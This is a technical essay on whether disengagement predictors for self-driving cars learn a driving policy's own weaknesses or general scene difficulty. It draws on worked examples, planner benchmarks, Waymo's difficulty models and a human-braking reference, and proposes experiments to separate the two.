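A and B share the factor of 2.5, and the factor of 4 is specific to A. The split is different in absolute numbers. A has 18 more disengagements at junctions than on calm roads and B has 3 more, so 15 of A's 18, or 83%, are specific to A. Engineers who publish such a split need to state whether they calculated it from ratios or differences.

A predictor that only flags junctions has an AUC of 0.71 on A's windows. Its AUC would be the same if B had also disengaged in 20 junction windows, but then none of the rise would be specific to A.

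Some weaknesses do not affect the ranking of scenes. If a policy C disengaged in 8 calm windows and 20 junction windows, its risk would rise from calm to junction windows by the same factor as B's, but would be four times as high as B's in both. A predictor trained on C's log would rank the two kinds of road correctly without showing that C is a poor driver.

Estimating A's own factor also takes far more data than the example suggests. The example has so few disengagements on calm roads that a 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 0.4 to 36, even if all the windows are independent. With ten times as many windows and the same rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 8.

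Safety drivers could also account for some of the factor. If A's drivers are more nervous at junctions than B's, they will take over more often there, and the extra takeovers will look like a weakness of A. The two fleets would have to share safety drivers to rule this out.

### Why the shared part may still be a weakness

The shared factor measures scene difficulty only if B is competent at junctions, which it may not be. If both policies learned from similar recordings and use similar cameras, they may both overlook cyclists who come out from behind parked vans. The shared factor of 2.5 would then include this shared weakness.

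Data from human drivers could separate the two. Humans do not disengage, so engineers would have to count something that all drivers can have, such as near-misses. Suppose that humans had 1.5 times as many near-misses at the junctions as on the calm roads, and that near-misses rose by the same factors as disengagements for A and B. Then

$$10 = 1.5 \times 1.67 \times 4,$$

where 1.5 is the difficulty that humans also face, 1.67 is the common weakness of A and B, and 4 is A's own weakness.

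Tests have found weaknesses that different driving systems share. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared eight autopilots and found that all of them failed in at least two types of scenario while switching from caution to making progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested six driving policies on the same images of pedestrians. In all six, making the images look like night changed the planned driving more than the pedestrian did. A changed plan is not necessarily a failure, and some caution at night is sensible, but most people would expect a competent driver to respond more to a person in the road than to the light.

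Avoidable crashes are more direct evidence. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), two learned planners drove through 82 simulated scenes in which the vehicle ahead braked but a collision was avoidable. Flow Planner failed in 57% of these scenes, compared with 14% of the original scenes they were made from. Diffusion Planner failed in 28%, compared with 9%. The failure rate rose by a factor of about 3.1 for both planners, and by a further factor of 1.3 for Flow Planner. The shared rise cannot come from impossible scenes, since a better planner could have avoided the collisions. It could still partly reflect scenes that are hard for humans too, because avoiding a crash may require a fast reaction.

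### Uncertainty is a different question

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training examples would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or from information missing from the inputs, and it would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. These resemble policy weakness and scene difficulty, respectively, but may not match them exactly.

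A predictor trained on a million of A's junction windows may estimate, with almost no epistemic uncertainty, that 2% of them precede a disengagement, yet still be unable to identify which ones. If it had been trained on only 50 junction windows, one of which preceded a disengagement, its best estimate would also be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. In both cases, A's own weakness could account for most of the risk or none of it.

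A policy weakness may involve no uncertainty. If A turned into the path of every oncoming tram, a predictor could learn to predict this error every time. By contrast, a child running out from behind a parked car may be impossible to foresee, and this aleatoric uncertainty affects every driver on that street. A sensor that could detect a child behind the parked car would reduce the uncertainty without making the street safer for other drivers.

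Epistemic uncertainty in the driving policy, rather than in the failure predictor, is closer to a policy weakness. Kuhn describes an experiment in which Richter and Roy trained a radio-controlled car in the corridors of some buildings. A second network learned to reconstruct images from those corridors. When it reconstructed an image badly, the car treated the place as unfamiliar and drove more slowly. After the researchers retrained the system on images from new buildings, the car drove faster there without additional collisions. The corridors had not become easier, so the earlier problem lay in the car's training.

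A policy can be weak for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Kuhn also lists poor design and ambiguous or corrupted input as causes of failure. A badly designed policy can assign full confidence to a wrong action on a street it has seen thousands of times.

### The best case for each reading

The argument that a predictor learns policy weakness starts from the fact that all its labels come from one system. Hecker and colleagues expect drivability to improve when the driving model improves, particularly if engineers add sensors. Kuhn emphasises that test drives yield system-specific failure data, from which a classifier can learn a system's typical failure patterns. In principle, the classifier can learn them from images alone. If a policy brakes late for white lorries, a predictor trained on its disengagements can learn to predict high risk whenever a white lorry is ahead. That prediction would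 reflect a weakness in the policy, even though the predictor's input contains only the scene.

This requires enough examples of each pattern. BMW's disengagements had many different causes, and perhaps only a handful involved any one weakness of the software. General difficulty is easier to learn because it appears in far more examples. Kuhn's reason for using vehicle state also fits this view. He expects overly complex situations to cause abrupt steering or braking whatever the specific problem is, which would be true of many policies. Hecker and colleagues likewise began by conjecturing that failures are more common in heavy traffic, at complex intersections and in bad weather, all of which are hard for human drivers too.

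BMW's camera predictor could be accurate because it learned the policy's weaknesses or because it learned which scenes are difficult. A model's inputs don't settle which it learned, since a model given only the scene may have learned one policy's quirks, and a model given the policy's plans may use them only as a sign of a busy road. Separating the two explanations requires changing the policy while keeping the scenes the same.

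### A difficulty model trained on several planners

Waymo regularly tests new planners by running them through recorded scenes in simulation. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, used the results to train a model of scene difficulty. Each example was a short recording from the fleet, labeled 1 if a planner under development caused a collision or near-miss in the simulation and 0 otherwise. They trained the model on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples.

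The model receives a compressed version of two top-down pictures. One shows the path of the recording car, and the other shows the road layout and the paths of other road users. Because the pictures cover the whole recording, the model can use events that would not yet have happened when a warning system had to make its prediction. It rates a recorded scene and does not forecast a disengagement.

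Bronstein and colleagues deliberately withheld the planner's identity, so that the model would average over the planners' individual quirks:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{scene})=\sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,P(\text{failure}\mid\text{scene},\pi).$$

Here $w_\pi$ is the share of simulations that used planner $\pi$. They hoped that this would reveal the scene's inherent difficulty.

Averaging over planners reduces the effect of one planner's weakness but does not remove it. If the simulations used policies A and B from the worked example equally often, the average risk would rise 6.25-fold, from 2 in 1,000 on calm roads to 12.5 in 1,000 at junctions. That is well above the 2.5-fold rise common to both policies. With nine policies like B and one like A, the rise would be 3.25-fold. Averaging would not reduce the effect of a weakness that all the planners share.

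They then tested whether the scores applied to a new driving agent, which had learned mainly by imitating recorded driving. The agent's data was collected more than six months after the difficulty model's. The agent's collision rate rose with the difficulty score. So did its rates of leaving the road and straying from its route, even though the difficulty model had learned only from collisions and near-misses. This is good evidence that many of the same scenes are hard for different policies.

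It is less clear how specific those shared difficulties are. About half of a random subset of the recordings showed no other moving road users, and another quarter showed some that may not have been close enough to affect the car. A score that only separated empty roads from busy ones would therefore predict many of the agent's collisions. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules for discarding such scenes might replace the model.

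The scenes were hard for planners that Waymo was still developing, but "inherent" difficulty doesn't mean they were hard for a person. Human drivers or thoroughly tested planners drove in the original recordings, presumably safely in nearly all of them.

The training results suggest that some of the difficulty depended on the agent's training data. Bronstein and colleagues trained versions of the same agent on different tenths of the data and tested them on the same scenes. The version trained on the easiest tenth collided in 4.15% of test scenes, compared with 1.50% for a version trained on a random tenth. A version that saw difficult scenes more often collided in 1.17%. Training only on the hardest tenth greatly reduced collisions in the hardest scenes, but performance in easy scenes stayed the same or got worse. A predictor trained on one version's failures would therefore have learned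 a different pattern of risk from one trained on another's, even though the versions differed only in their training data.

### Several policies in the same scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used the same kind of difficulty score to sort test scenes for four policies. Behavioural cloning and MGAIL both imitate recordings, but MGAIL trains in a simulator. SAC learns by trial and error from penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road, and BC-SAC combines these penalties with imitation.

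The table shows how often each policy crashed or left the road after training on the full dataset. The rise column compares the hardest 1% of scenes with the hardest 50%.

| Policy | Hardest 50% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% | Rise | Unselected scenes |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.14% | 6.72% | 9.74% | 1.9 times | 4.35% |
| MGAIL | 3.40% | 4.22% | 7.28% | 2.1 times | 2.48% |
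| SAC | 4.12% | 4.64% | 5.29% | 1.3 times | 6.66% |
| BC-SAC | 2.64% | 2.88% | 3.72% | 1.4 times | 3.35% |

All four policies fail more often as the difficulty score rises, so the score partly reflects difficulty that they share. But the size of the rise differs a good deal between policies. SAC has the smallest rise, a factor of 1.3. If that is the shared part, MGAIL's rise includes a further factor of about 1.7 that is specific to that policy. SAC's factor is uncertain because its results varied considerably across the three training runs.

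The two policies that rely entirely on imitation have the steepest rises. Lu and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to the small number of difficult scenes in recordings, and they treat the difficulty score partly as a measure of how rare a scene is. When they trained on the hardest 10% of scenes instead, both policies' failure rates in the hardest 1% fell by about 40%. Much of what the score had measured as difficulty was therefore something developers could fix.

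SAC is an exception because it fails more often in unselected scenes than in the hardest ones. The unselected scenes come from a different period, so the comparison is imperfect. Another likely reason is that SAC drives too slowly, covering only 78% of the recorded car's distance. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths without reacting, and in one published example, a vehicle hits SAC from behind after SAC slows down in an intersection. Such failures would be partly a weakness of SAC and partly an artefact of the simulator. The simulator also contributes to BC-SAC's failures. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues examined, another vehicle ran into BC-SAC because BC-SAC had departed from the recorded drive.

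Policies differ more sharply in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), which tested eight planners in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The table gives their scores out of 100 for three kinds of manoeuvre.

| Planner | Leaving a parking space | Left turn at traffic lights | Right turn without traffic lights |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| PDM-Lite | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
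| TCP | 1.2 | 29.2 | 100.0 |
| InterFuser | 1.4 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| MTR+MPC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TF++ | 88.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CaRL | 100.0 | 18.0 | 100.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

CaRL leaves parking spaces perfectly and does badly in left turns, while Diffusion-Planner does the opposite. No single ranking of scenes by difficulty can explain this reversal. A predictor trained on CaRL's failures would learn to warn at traffic lights and one trained on Diffusion-Planner's would learn to warn in parking spaces, so neither would be much use for the other planner.

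These planners differ more than two successive versions of a company's software would. Some receive exact positions from the simulator, while others must detect objects with simulated sensors. A fleet's own policies may share many more of their weaknesses, which would make their disengagements look more like the result of scene difficulty.

### Comparing assisted cars with human braking

Wang and Zhou studied real disengagements, using human braking as a reference. They examined 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car began to close on the vehicle ahead, and in 308 of these the assistance disengaged within three seconds.

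The human reference is their model of braking after a takeover, which gives the driver's acceleration as

$$a = -3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\Lambda.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second, $s$ is the gap in metres and $\Lambda$ is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. The model responds after about a third of a second. It brakes harder when the gap is closing quickly relative to its size, and harder still at high speed.

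*Excess looming* is the amount by which the car's actual looming exceeds the model's after one simulated second that starts from the car's real state:

$$D=\max(0,\ \Lambda_{\text{car}}-\Lambda_{\text{model}}).$$

Suppose a car at 90 km/h is 50 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 2 m/s. Its looming is 0.040 per second, and the formula gives braking of about 0.6 m/s². If the assistance does not brake and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, after one second the gap is 48 metres and looming has risen to 0.042. The modelled driver, whose braking takes a moment to build up, would have slowed by about 0.4 m/s in that time, reducing looming to 0.033. The excess is just over 0.008 per second.

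Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second (95% confidence interval 10% to 31%). The statistical model accounted for the car's speed, the closing speed, the current looming and how fast it was changing. The association also held when Wang and Zhou compared episodes from the same drives and when they left out the five drivers with the most data.

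This suggests that drivers respond to something about the assistance as well as to the urgency of the scene. But excess looming improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.756 to 0.765 on drivers not in the training data. When false alarms occurred in about 5% of uneventful episodes, the predictor caught 48% of disengagements, and only 29% at least a second in advance. A standard machine-learning model given the car's recent motion did about as well without the human reference.

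The small gain does not show that policy weakness is small. If the cruise control braked too late two seconds ago, the gap is now closing faster than it should be, which increases the current looming. A statistical model that controls for current looming therefore attributes part of the policy's contribution to the scene.

The human reference is also imperfect because the drivers had just taken over in a closing situation and may have braked harder than people usually do.

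Wang and Zhou found that adding excess looming raised the AUC by 0.010 in cars whose speed openpilot was set to control and by 0.002 in cars with the manufacturer's cruise control. The confidence intervals overlap too much to establish a difference. A larger comparison would be needed to show whether departures from human braking explain more disengagements under one controller than under another.

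### Crossing the policies

The most direct test would train one predictor on policy A's log and another on policy B's, then test both on both policies. The right comparison is between the two predictors on the same policy's drives, because one predictor's score can drop from one policy to the other even when it transfers well. In the worked example, a predictor that flags junctions has an AUC of 0.71 on A but only 0.61 on B. A predictor trained on B's own log would also score 0.61 on B, because junctions are only slightly riskier for that policy.

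A more sensitive version would use only scenes in which exactly one of the policies disengaged. For each scene, researchers would check whether the predictor trained on the log of the policy that disengaged gave the higher probability. If both predictors measured only scene difficulty, their probabilities would differ only by chance, and that predictor would give the higher one half the time.

In the worked example, if disengagements are independent, only one policy would disengage in about 25 of 1,000 junction scenes. Policy A would disengage in about 20 of those, so well-calibrated predictors would identify the right policy 80% of the time. That would be clear evidence that the predictors had learned about the policies. A result near 50% would mean that they had learned shared risk, but it would not show whether that risk came from difficult scenes or from weaknesses common to both policies.

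Two cars cannot drive through the same traffic at the same moment, so comparing policies in identical scenes requires a simulator, with all the problems of counterfactual replay. On the road, a company could randomly assign the policies to its test cars each morning and have both groups drive the same routes. Safety drivers would rotate between the cars without knowing which policy was in use. The scenes would then be similar on average, and differences in the drivers' caution would largely cancel out.

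Engineers can also look for policy weakness without a second policy by making a scene easier. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* uses the expectation that a policy should behave consistently when its surroundings become less restrictive. If a car merges safely into a 40-metre gap but fails to merge into a 60-metre gap in otherwise identical traffic, the difficulty of the scene cannot explain the failure.

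### Before and after an update

A software update changes the policy but leaves most of the roads the same. Suppose engineers improve how A handles junctions, and its disengagements there fall from 20 to 8 per 1,000 windows. If the old predictor uses only the scene, it will still predict 20. Its probabilities will be 2.5 times the actual rate at junctions but still correct on calm roads. This would show that at least 12 of the 20 disengagements came from a weakness that engineers could fix, and that the predictor's estimates had included that weakness.

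The old predictor may still have a fairly high AUC after the update, because junctions remain riskier than calm roads. Researchers who looked only at the AUC could wrongly conclude that the predictor had learned scene difficulty. They need to compare predicted and observed disengagement rates for each type of scene.

If the disengagement rate at junctions does not change after a policy repair, the scenes may be hard for everyone, or the repair may have failed. A fall in disengagements everywhere is also ambiguous, since safety drivers may trust the new version more. Running the old and new versions in the same weeks would remove differences in season and roadworks, and not telling drivers which version they have would reduce the effect of trust.

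### Adding a measure of human difficulty

Researchers could train a separate model to predict near-misses or emergency braking in human driving on the same roads. If $H$ is its risk score and $F$ is the failure predictor's score, they could fit

$$\log\frac{P(d)}{1-P(d)} = a + bH + cF$$

to new disengagements $d$ and see whether the failure predictor still contributes. A value of $c$ near zero would mean that it adds nothing to what human driving already shows. A large $c$ would mean that it has learned some other source of risk, which could be the policy's own weakness, a weakness common to many policies or the caution of the fleet's supervisors. Including a predictor trained on another company's disengagements as a third score would help to separate the first two.

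Human drivers slow down at junctions they find difficult, so their near-misses may understate how difficult those junctions are. A difficulty score based on near-misses would then attribute too much of the risk to the policy. But slowing down is part of competent driving, so a policy that does not slow down at these junctions has a weakness.

Safety drivers provide another rough human baseline. After a manual disengagement, the driver usually gets the car through the scene, which suggests that a competent human could handle it. But the driver may have had to deal with a problem the policy had created, such as the car already being halfway into the wrong lane. The best comparison would be with human drivers who approached the same junction without automation.

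### Adding the policy's plan

The final test would compare a predictor that receives only the scene with one that also receives the policy's planned path. If the path improves prediction, it contains information about this drive that the first predictor could not get from the scene. In Kuhn's results, adding planned paths to the camera images helped little more than adding vehicle state, so most of the gain could come from information that paths and vehicle state share, such as the car's speed.

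As a control, engineers could run a second policy, B, on the inputs recorded while policy A was driving, and give the predictor B's planned path in place of A's. If B's path improved the prediction of A's disengagements just as much, the gain would come from scene information that any plan would reflect, such as a bend in the road or a car blocking the lane. If only A's path helped, the predictor would be using something specific to A.

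If including the planned path does not improve the prediction, the result would be harder to interpret. Policy A may always make the same mistake in the same kind of scene, so a predictor trained on A's log could learn the mistake from the camera images alone. The path would then be redundant even though the entire risk came from A's weakness.
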